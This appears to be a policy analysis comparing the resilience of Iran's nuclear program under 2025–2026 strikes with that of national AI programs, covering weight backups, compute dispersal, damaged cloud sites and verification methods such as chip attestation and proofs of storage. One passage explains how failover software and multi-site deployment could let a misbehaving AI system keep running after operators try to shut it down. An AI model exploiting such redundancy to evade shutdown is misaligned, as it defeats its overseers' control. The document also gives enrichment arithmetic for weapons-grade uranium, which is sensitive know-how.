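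Estimates of the delay differed widely from the start. The Trump administration spoke of years, and American officials put the delay at about two years, but a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months. American analysts thought Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards, according to a May 2026 Reuters report cited in The New Republic's *Trump’s Iran War Is a Bigger Bust Than We Knew*. Those ranges imply that the strikes added between three and nine months.

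Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The time to a first bomb depends on the quickest remaining route, which might use old stocks and a small hidden workshop. The time to restore the program is how long Iran would need to replace everything it lost, which could be several years even if a single bomb were only months away. An attacker that fears one bomb should use the first estimate in the rule that weighs delay against cost, while one that fears a large arsenal should pay more attention to the second.

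The strikes severely damaged Iran's nuclear program as a whole. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reviews the damage by production step. The strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow, along with workshops for making more. They destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use, and its main facility for making uranium metal, which goes into the core of a bomb. Israel also killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists.

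Parts of Iran's program may have survived, according to the same analysis. Iran had nearly 4,000 centrifuges that weren't running, which made them less vulnerable to the blasts, and it may have had others at undeclared sites. It had also trained many more scientists than Israel killed.

### The missing uranium

Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). The European Council on Foreign Relations judged that the stockpile was largely intact but trapped in the bombed complex at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies watch the site and are confident they would notice an attempt to dig the uranium out. But Iran may have moved some of it before or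 during the war.

The stockpile matters so much because enriching it to weapons grade would take far less work than starting from natural uranium. If Iran enriched all 440 kilograms to 90 percent and left 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste, it would get about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. By the formula for separative work, each kilogram would take about 2.2 separative work units (SWU), compared with about 200 SWU from natural uranium. One bomb's worth would take about 56 SWU. Iran's older centrifuges each did 1 SWU a year, so 200 of them could finish that work in about three and a half months.

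Two hundred centrifuges is about one percent of the number Iran had been operating. So few would normally be of little use to a nuclear program, but with this stockpile they could be enough for a few weapons. Iran would still have to recover the uranium, run the centrifuges undetected, convert the enriched uranium to metal and build a working bomb.

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, an unfinished one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that day and the visit never took place. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, which came under attack, but that nobody outside Iran has confirmed its location or condition. The IAEA also can't locate about 8,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

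On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, Iran revealed that it had a spare plant at Isfahan but did not say exactly where. This disclosure was a middle course between openness and secrecy, but its timing makes it a poor test of deterrence. Israel must have prepared its attack well before then, and one day was hardly enough for any government to reconsider a war.

### Renewed attacks in 2026

In late February 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near sites where Iran was thought to store enriched uranium, as well as activity at Natanz and Fordow. The agency couldn't tell what the activity was for. According to Newsbeast's *Θρίλερ με τα πυρηνικά του Ιράν*, a Greek news report, satellite images showed that Iran had spread its program across underground and camouflaged sites, and nonproliferation experts warned that another attack would not easily succeed.

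The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Newsbeast's *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής* summarizes an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that they struck between six and nine nuclear or nuclear-related sites by early April. Most of the sites involved designing and building a weapon rather than enriching uranium. One was a secret site east of Tehran where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were working on a critical part of a bomb. Another was Taleghan 2, an explosives-testing building that Iran had rebuilt and heavily armored after an earlier bombing. Satellite images showed three large craters where bombs had gone through the new shell.

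Construction like that at Taleghan 2 is visible from above, so seeing the armor may have helped the attackers choose a suitable bomb. Israel also attacked the secret site near Tehran, though the description of that site is Israel's own claim.

American intelligence agencies didn't think the new war had changed how long Iran would need to build a bomb. According to The New Republic, this was because most of the attacks were on conventional forces and the enriched uranium was still there. The institute thinks the unchanged estimate doesn't make sense without more explanation, because the damage to Iran's weapon-building sites was so serious. Nobody outside Iran can say which view is right without access to the sites.

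Iran has shown little sign of rebuilding what it lost. On 27 October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA hadn't identified any work to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in either year, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same about enrichment earlier in the year. This doesn't rule out new work at other sites, which Iran would have reason to prefer because its old sites are known targets.

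In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and that it still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran refused to discuss restarting inspections while President Trump was threatening more attacks. On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that no further military action was needed because economic pressure was working, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

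The 2011 Belfer Center brief warned that an attack on a program as advanced as Iran's could speed up its pursuit of a weapon. So far, Iran has not visibly raced to build a bomb, though it has not given up its uranium either. The brief also warned that attacks drive programs out of sight, and this has happened in Iran. Inspectors who used to visit its facilities almost daily can now enter hardly any of the important ones.

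### Whether hardening deterred, postponed or changed the weapon

Fordow's rock did not deter an attack, but it may have helped to postpone one. The plant was public knowledge for almost 16 years before the United States bombed it, a long time for a program that needed only a few years to make progress. No one bombed Natanz during those years either, although it was the larger plant and Iran said it was under threat. Fordow could have protected Natanz, as some Iranians hoped, by making an attack on Natanz seem pointless. But the delay could equally have come from negotiations, including the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment, or from fear of Iranian retaliation in the Strait of Hormuz, which Fuhrmann had mentioned as a reason for American caution.

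There is better evidence that hardening changed the weapon. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without bombs. When the United States bombed the enrichment plants, it used its GBU-57s. In September 2026, a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that might penetrate even deeper, according to Al-Monitor. The target under discussion was Pickaxe Mountain, another Iranian nuclear site. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it. The site's known depth may be protecting it for now, but it has also given American engineers a depth to design for.

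This is consistent with Green and Long's condition about countermeasures. Fordow might have been a lasting obstacle to a regional power acting without American help, but against a superpower with a large weapons budget, it provided protection for an uncertain number of years.

A government can also see a rival's growing ability to resist attack as a reason to attack sooner. Rubio gave direct evidence of this when he explained the 2026 attack partly by saying that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" around its nuclear program. He also gave other reasons, including that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would retaliate against the United States, so it is hard to say how much the shield mattered.

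### Why the cases can't isolate resilience

Attacks on nuclear programs are so rare that one more case could noticeably change any average. The Belfer Center brief counted arguably only three attacks up to 2011 that were aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure rather than made as part of a wider war: Norway, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A broader count includes 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. In that group, the peacetime attacks caused only a little delay, and the wartime ones were less effective still because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important targets were.

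Attackers also choose their targets. Israel struck Iraq and Syria before either could make a bomb, when each had a single critical facility. If attackers tend to strike when they expect to succeed, past strikes probably caused longer delays than a strike on a more resilient program would. The lack of attacks on resilient programs could be a sign that resilience works, or that no one feared those programs, and the record looks the same in either case.

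It is also usually unclear what attackers believed. Bush's memoir describes how easily he thought the Syrian reactor could be destroyed, but there is no comparable account of whether Indian leaders knew about Pakistan's reserve cascades, or of how many hidden plants Israel expected to find in Iran. A table of what each program actually had can only partly replace such accounts.

Retaliation is the hardest explanation to exclude. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study of the decisions to bomb Iraq and Syria, lists the possible consequences of attacking, from sanctions to missile fire on Israeli cities and all-out war. States with resilient programs can often inflict this kind of harm. Iran could too, but its enemies attacked anyway. By early May 2026, the second war had cost the United States at least $25 billion, and the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had caused an energy crisis.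 That fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that states will accept serious harm to stop a program they fear.

Iran and North Korea both had several enrichment plants by the 2020s, and outsiders were unsure whether either country had more. Only Iran was attacked, even though it had put one of its plants inside a mountain, while North Korea's original plant at Yongbyon is in a conspicuous building that satellites photograph regularly. North Korea's nuclear weapons, and its artillery that can reach Seoul, seem to have protected its centrifuges better than building underground protected Iran's.

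## How well a national AI program could survive an attack

An AI developer that loses its model weights can restore them from another copy, whereas a country that loses its enriched uranium has to make more. The rest of an AI program is much harder to duplicate. Chips come from a few factories, data centers need enormous amounts of power and cooling, and engineers take years to learn their work. An attack on a national program would probably not erase its best model, but it could delay work on the next one.

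### The size of a frontier model

Companies seldom publish the number of weights, also called parameters, in their most capable models, but a few have given figures. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examined a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights of such a model would take up

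1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send and a 20-terabyte model about four and a half hours. The larger model fits on one large hard drive, so an owner could keep copies in ten cities for a few thousand dollars' worth of drives.

A saved copy of an unfinished model, called a checkpoint, is larger than a copy of the finished model because resuming training requires a more precise version of each parameter and a record of its recent changes. Common methods need about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion parameters. That is still cheap to store, so a developer can keep many checkpoints in distant places.

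### What a copy needs before it is useful

Using the weights requires loading them into chips. If the owner compresses each parameter to one byte, a trillion-parameter model needs 1 terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips could hold the model. Two standard servers with eight chips each would hold it and leave some memory for the computation.

A government with one surviving copy and two surviving servers could therefore keep using its best model, though only for a small number of people at a time. Training takes far more chips. Meituan claims to have used 50,000, about 3,000 times as many as the 16 in those two servers. An attacker might destroy almost all of a country's AI chips and stop it from training a better model, but leave it able to use the one it already has.

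The owner also needs software that works on the surviving chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. If a developer lost its Nvidia chips in an attack and had only Chinese ones left, its engineers might spend months adapting their programs.

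Experienced engineers are the hardest part of an AI program to copy. They know which training data worked, how to recognize a failing run and which faults they can ignore. A company can prepare by placing experienced people at every site and practicing a move from one site to another. But this work takes them away from developing the next model, and the people at a spare site can help after an attack only if they survive it.

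### How much compute the largest sites hold

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power available to the computing hardware at each site. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

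These figures exclude cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI usually adds about 20 percent for these at Amazon sites, which would bring New Carlisle's total need to roughly 1,240 megawatts at its peak. About one in five of the estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order of the top three could easily be different.

Even a much smaller site would be hard to hide. New Carlisle has about 1,000 megawatts of power, 5,000 times the 0.2 megawatts that the two centrifuge halls at Yongbyon would draw. Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But it has more trouble finding data centers that use less than 100 megawatts, so an owner trying to hide its capacity could spread it over sites of that size. Matching New Carlisle would take more than ten of them.

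Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The five largest American sites that Epoch AI tracked at the end of March 2026 were New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the two Colossus sites. Together they had the computing power of about 2.1 million H100 chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, so those five sites held about 10 percent of the world's AI compute.

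Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned page based on Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States has 77.6 percent of the capacity in clusters with known locations. If that share held for all AI chips, the United States would have had about 15.7 million units. The five largest sites would have held about 13 percent of those, slightly more than their share of the world total. Destroying all five would leave most of the country's AI chips intact.

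A single developer can be far more exposed to an attack than the country as a whole. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million units in July 2026, while its owner's other tracked site, Colossus 1, had 280,000. Colossus 2 would then hold about 80 percent of the company's tracked capacity. Other owners spread their capacity across more sites. The five largest cloud companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google has more than a dozen tracked sites. These companies could move some work between their buildings without waiting for the government to arrange it.

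China's sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes an estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China would lose less in any one attack, but it would have more trouble replacing the chips.

### Drone damage to Amazon's data centers

The Iranian attacks on Amazon's cloud business in March 2026 provide some evidence about recovery. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon soon confirmed damage to three data centers. In a statement published by Fortune (2026), the company said that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting had caused water damage. A data center can therefore lose its computers even if no explosion reaches them.

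Many customers recovered within days by moving to Amazon data centers in Europe, Asia or the United States. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, restored its website this way and filled in missing data by hand from its local computers. It reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were also running again, but one bank's app was still down.

The damaged sites recovered much more slowly, and Iran attacked again before Amazon finished repairs. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported a new disruption on 24 March. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

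In September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three availability zones in the Emirates. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, and that the company said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers in both countries had lost data permanently. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes Amazon as saying that most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was replacing damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

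The easiest precaution for AI developers is to keep copies of the weights in another country, or at least another region, because the same attack may hit a second building nearby. Replacing lost compute is harder. A news website needs only a tiny share of a distant data center's capacity, while a large training run may need hundreds of thousands of chips that other customers are already using. The quick recovery of Amazon's customers is therefore weak evidence that a national AI program could recover as fast.

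### Losing a run, a site or the chip supply

If an attack only interrupts a training run, the developer can resume from the last checkpoint. If it saves a checkpoint every six hours, it loses three hours of work on average, plus the time needed to restart. If sabotage goes unnoticed for three weeks, the developer loses at least three weeks of work, even if it still has a checkpoint from before the sabotage.

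Destroying a site also destroys its chips. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Expansion can be faster once the land and power are available. In Epoch AI's records, Colossus 2 had no working capacity in early September 2025, 280,000 H100 equivalents in October and 560,000 the following April. A country at war might build more slowly because it would have to repair power lines, protect workers and find new transformers, which manufacturers often make to order.

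Unfinished data centers can serve as a reserve. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, wrote that companies had over 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. That is more than twenty times the capacity of Colossus 2. Only some of the capacity under construction was for AI, and much was far from ready, but an owner that lost one site might be able to send its next chips to another.

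New chips can quickly make up for a large loss if they keep arriving. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but chip deliveries continue on schedule.

| Years after the attack | Planned compute | Actual compute | Time behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 10 months |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 4 months |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 2 months |

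The country regains its original 100 units in less than a year. The loss matters less over time because most of the chips the country will use in the third year didn't exist at the time of the attack. But the country never gets back the computing it would have done in the meantime.

The same effect appears in the model of strikes on compute mentioned earlier. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's current compute made little difference if the country kept building as planned. The longest delay from an early attack on the chip factories was almost ten times the longest delay from destroying compute. Attacking the factories helped the attacker less as superintelligence approached, because the defender had already installed most of the chips it needed.

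The most effective campaign in the model combined a large first strike with continued attacks that destroyed 90 percent of new compute every month. That would mean a long war against a country's industry, which would be extremely dangerous between nuclear powers. A smaller attack could backfire if the government responded by giving the leading AI company 90 percent of the remaining compute, because that company might then have more chips for research than before the attack.

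The model probably overstates how fast some countries would recover, because it assumes they would keep building at the planned pace. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure another data center after an attack destroyed one, and a government might have other wartime expenses. The model also treats compute as the only target and leaves out attacks on staff, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of methods could delay a program longer.

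If chip deliveries stop, the country in the table has only 10 units until someone rebuilds the factories or it finds another supplier. China would have particular trouble replacing lost imports. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huawei's chips also depend on scarce high-speed memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. The United States has many more chips but depends on Taiwan for new ones.

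### Training across distant sites

A developer whose chips are spread over several sites would like to use them all to train one model. The usual way to do this is to give each site a complete copy of the model and a different part of the training data. Each site uses its data to calculate changes to the model's weights. The sites then exchange these changes, average them and apply the result, so that all the copies stay the same.

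For a trillion-parameter model, the suggested changes come to about 2 terabytes if each takes two bytes. Sending them over a connection of one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If each step of training takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during the exchange, they spend only about 56 percent of their time working. Exchanging less often helps. If the sites work for k steps of T seconds between exchanges, and each exchange takes x seconds, the share of time spent working is

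kT / (kT + x)

With 100 steps between exchanges, the share rises to more than 99 percent. On a connection a hundred times slower, it would be 56 percent again. But the copies drift apart between exchanges because each site trains on different data. If they drift too far, averaging them produces a worse model, and the developer has to do extra training to make up for it.

Sending data 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber adds a delay of about 10 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an exchange that takes 16 seconds. But chips in the same building also split individual calculations and may exchange results thousands of times in one step. A 10-millisecond delay each time would add tens of seconds to each step, so developers keep this kind of work inside one site.

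Nobody has publicly shown that a training cluster spread across several campuses works for the largest models. Epoch AI says such clusters are uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below the scale of the most capable models. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities has 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on the network, and efficiency depends heavily on the type of work.

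A side effect of distributed training is that it can survive the loss of a site. Every site holds the whole model, so the remaining sites can continue from the last exchange of updates with fewer chips. But a corrupted update from one site reaches all the others at the next exchange, and a fault in their common software can stop every site at once.

### One large site or five smaller ones

Suppose two programs have the same number of chips, and each has six months of training left at full speed. One keeps all its chips at a single site. The other splits them equally among five distant sites, and exchanging data between sites slows its training by 10 percent. Both keep checkpoints somewhere safe. Building and equipping replacement sites takes 20 months, no matter how many are needed.

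| Program | Months until training ends | Delay caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One site, no attack | 6.0 | None |
| One site, destroyed | 26.0 | 20.0 months |
| Five sites, no attack | 6.7 | None |
| Five sites, one destroyed | 8.3 | 1.7 months |
| Five sites, four destroyed | 22.2 | 15.6 months |
| Five sites, all destroyed | 26.7 | 20.0 months |

If the attacker can destroy only one site, dispersal reduces the delay from 20 months to less than two. But it adds about three weeks to training time, even if no attack comes.

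Dispersal helps much less against an attacker who can strike every site. If the attacker has an independent 0.9 chance of destroying each, the expected delay is 18 months for the program with one site and 17.7 months for the program with five, so dispersal does little except force the attacker to strike more sites. As with spare centrifuge plants, five sites help much more if the attacker can't find them all or doesn't dare to attack so many.

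Borrowed chips can shorten the delay for the program with one site. If its owner can take over a commercial data center half as large within two months, it finishes the remaining work 14 months after the attack, and the delay falls from 20 months to eight. If the attack destroyed the only copies of the checkpoint, the owner would also have to repeat the first six months of training.

### The cost of burying a data center

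Hardening could protect a program without dividing it, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would be too slow and expensive for a state trying to dominate AI. They write that building a very large data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That would leave less money for chips, and cooling would be much harder than in smaller underground facilities. A rival could also sabotage the project during the long construction, or recruit an insider, whom hardening would not stop.

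They give these figures without a calculation. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, a bunker that takes three to five times as long would take four and a half to seven and a half years. The time may be a bigger problem than the money. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site would use about twelve times as much power after three extra years of construction, and the bunker might be too small when it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that adding ten times as many chips to an underground site would be prohibitively difficult.

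The cost is harder to judge because it depends on the size of the project. Stargate UAE, the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, is a 1-gigawatt cluster priced at $30 billion. At that rate, an above-ground 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion. Several hundred billion dollars for an underground one would be at least twice as much. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't independently estimate the cost of digging.

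The Emirates may provide better evidence. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says officials are changing the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. They will probably spread most of it across the country, and are considering putting some of it underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how this would affect the cost or schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

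Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves, so building underground is feasible on a smaller scale. A government could keep checkpoints and enough chips to run its best model at such a site, while leaving the main training sites above ground. This would protect the AI it already has and cost much less than burying the training sites too, but it would do little to keep the next model on schedule after an attack.

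The Emirati plan also includes cheaper protection, such as blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. These measures could have reduced the damage at the Amazon sites. They would help less against a superpower because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Rivals might object to heavier protection, which would count as a violation under the MAIM proposal.

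Stargate UAE could not rely on keeping its location secret. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, and two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the video showed it correctly.

### The price of dispersal

A missile attack on a dispersed program has to destroy many copies of the weights, but a thief needs only one. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, and the sites' risks are independent. With one site, the risk is 2 percent. With five, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is

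1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

Small sites may also have weaker security, because the owner has to divide its guards and security engineers among them. A stolen model is just as valuable if it comes from the least secure site.

The owner of a model can encrypt backup copies of its weights, store them in ten cities, and keep the key somewhere else, so that someone who steals a hard drive can't read the weights. But an attack that destroys the only key makes every backup useless. To prevent this, the owner could divide the key among five officials so that any three can restore it. Encryption protects copies in use less well, because ordinary chips have to work with the decrypted weights. Five sites that train or run the model therefore give spies more opportunities than one working site and four encrypted backups, though a single working site is easier to disable.

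Dispersal can also make an AI system harder for its own operators to shut down. If a system running in one data center began to behave dangerously, the operators could cut the power. If it ran at five sites in different regions, perhaps with different owners, they would have to shut it down at every site, and a copy they had forgotten about might keep running.

Software designed to survive attacks could make it harder to shut down a misbehaving AI. For example, a program might automatically restart its work in Ohio whenever a site in Texas stops responding. The software can't easily distinguish a missile strike on the Texas site from an engineer turning the site off because the AI was misbehaving. Unless the engineer can also stop the automatic restart, the work will resume in Ohio.

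Agreements between states would face the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch as one way to make their deterrence regime more stable, but it would have to work at every site that could run the model, including small ones a rival might not know about.

An owner could require each site to renew its permission to operate every week, and program the chips to stop if the permission doesn't arrive. That would make a shutdown much easier, because the operators could withhold permission. But if an attack destroyed the office that issued the permissions, all five sites would stop within a week. A second office would solve that problem, though the operators would then have to make sure they could tell both offices to stop issuing permissions.

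## What an AI program could prove about its resilience

An owner that has copied its weights and spread its chips over several sites still has to convince a rival that an attack would fail. The rival will want to know whether enough chips would survive, and whether the remaining chips, weights and staff could soon resume work together. Backup copies of the weights are so cheap that the rival probably assumes they exist, so evidence of spare compute should influence it more than evidence of backups.

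Most research on checking AI programs has an aim other than proving resilience. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check that a rival is obeying rules on large-scale AI. The states would have to account for the work at every known data center and also rule out hidden ones. An owner displaying its resilience has the easier task of showing that certain chips exist, but it must also show that those chips are free to take over the work.

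### Buildings and power

A rival can already count large data centers in satellite images and estimate their power from the cooling equipment, so the owner reveals almost nothing new by pointing them out.

The images don't show what is inside. Suppose an owner builds a 100-megawatt data center but has no chips for it. To bluff, the owner could run electric heaters in the halls to make the cooling equipment work hard. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $3.6 million a month. A real data center of that size would cost about $3 billion at the price of Stargate UAE. The owner would still have to pay for the building and its power supply, but not for the chips.

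Even a building full of chips may not be a reserve, because those chips may be busy with work that the owner can't interrupt. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

### A visit to a second data center

Visitors can see much more than a satellite can, but a tour like Hecker's at Yongbyon would leave them unsure whether the machines worked. Chips are easier to test than centrifuges. Modern AI chips have unique cryptographic keys that can be used to identify them, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The visitors could pick servers at random, have each chip sign a new random number with its key, and run a calculation on it. If a fifth of the servers were empty cases, a random sample of 20 would have about a 1 percent chance of missing them all.

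The owner might move chips from one site to the other between visits. Two groups of visitors could prevent this by testing both sites at the same hour and comparing the chips' identities. The visitors could also interview engineers separately about how they would take over the work. Baker and colleagues note that interviews need no new technology, but that their value depends on how well people lie.

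After the visitors leave, the owner could remove the chips or use them for something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras inside data centers and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves. It rates monitoring the entrances as highly feasible within two years, citing the inspection rules of START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continually confirm that certain chips stay off. Both proposals are meant to enforce limits on AI, but the same measures could show that a reserve of idle chips is still in place.

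A visit reveals the site's location, layout, cooling and security routines. With permanent monitoring, a rival would also learn if the owner moved its reserve.

### Locating chips from a distance

An owner could show that it has chips in different regions without revealing their addresses. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this the best-developed method of locating chips remotely and says it is harder to fake than GPS tracking or an internet address. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

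maximum distance = ½ × reply time × speed of light

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away, because the signal has to go there and back. Suppose two servers are 2,000 kilometers apart, and each gets a reply within 5 milliseconds from a different group of chips. The two groups must then be at least 500 kilometers apart. A rival would still have to search about 1.8 million square kilometers around each server, an area more than twice the size of Texas. Satellite images would make the search much easier if the chips were in large data centers.

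*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a chip's host can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. The host can also cut the power or refuse the test, although an owner trying to display its resilience would have no reason to.

A bluffer might instead extract the chips' secret keys and put them in a small device near the server. The same paper describes a possible defense that ties the reply to tiny differences in timing inside each processor. A rival also has to trust whoever made the chips and their keys. China, for example, might doubt a test that relied on an American manufacturer. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until there is much more research.

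A related bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for advanced AI chips that American companies export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it wouldn't necessarily let a foreign rival check where American chips are.

### Committing to the weights

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from its hash or to find another file with the same hash. A model's owner can publish the hash of its weights today and later produce the file to prove that it had the weights when it published the hash.

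The hash alone doesn't show that the file contains a useful model, because the hash of a file of random numbers would look no different. The owner and the rival could load the file onto a few servers that both had inspected, confirm its hash and then test the model. Baker and colleagues list building such "trusted clusters" among the work still to be done.

The owner could also delete the file after publishing its hash. In a proof of storage, the verifier guards against this by asking questions that only someone with the file can answer. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts with a simple method. Before handing the file to a custodian, the verifier chooses a secret random key, computes a hash of the key and the file together, and keeps the result. Later it reveals the key and asks the custodian to compute the same hash. The custodian couldn't have prepared the answer without knowing the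 key, so it must have access to the whole file.

This is slow for large files. Reading a 2-terabyte file at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, and the verifier needs a new key and hash for every check. Juels and Kaliski's faster method hides random check values in an encrypted copy of the file and asks for some of them. If the custodian has lost a share m of the file, its chance of passing k checks is

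(1 − m)^k

A custodian that has lost 20 percent of the file has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of passing 50 checks. One that has lost only a tiny part might pass, but the verifier can restore small losses using error-correcting data in the encrypted copy. All this might make the file about 15 percent larger.

Both methods require someone who has the file to prepare the checks. The owner won't give its weights to a rival, and the rival won't trust checks the owner prepared, because the owner might have kept only the answers and not the weights.

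A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The owner divides an encrypted copy of the weights into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeats this until only one remains, and publishes it. The rival asks for blocks at random, and the custodian returns each block with the other hashes needed to recompute the published one. For 2 terabytes in 4-kilobyte blocks, this takes 29 hashes per block. Encryption stops the blocks from leaking any weights, but the rival still needs separate evidence that the encrypted file contains the model.

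### Showing that the copies are far apart

Custodians in five cities could all pass these checks while sharing one copy. Three hundred 4-kilobyte blocks total 1.2 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about a millisecond. A custodian without the file could therefore get the answers from one that has it.

A proof of replication makes this harder by giving each custodian a differently encoded copy. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) explains that some versions combine a slow encoding with a short deadline. If encoding takes an hour and the custodian has ten seconds to answer, the custodian must already have its own encoded copy. Filecoin, a network whose users pay others to store their files, uses proofs of this type. According to *FileInsurer* (2022), Filecoin also repeats its checks to confirm that each copy is still stored.

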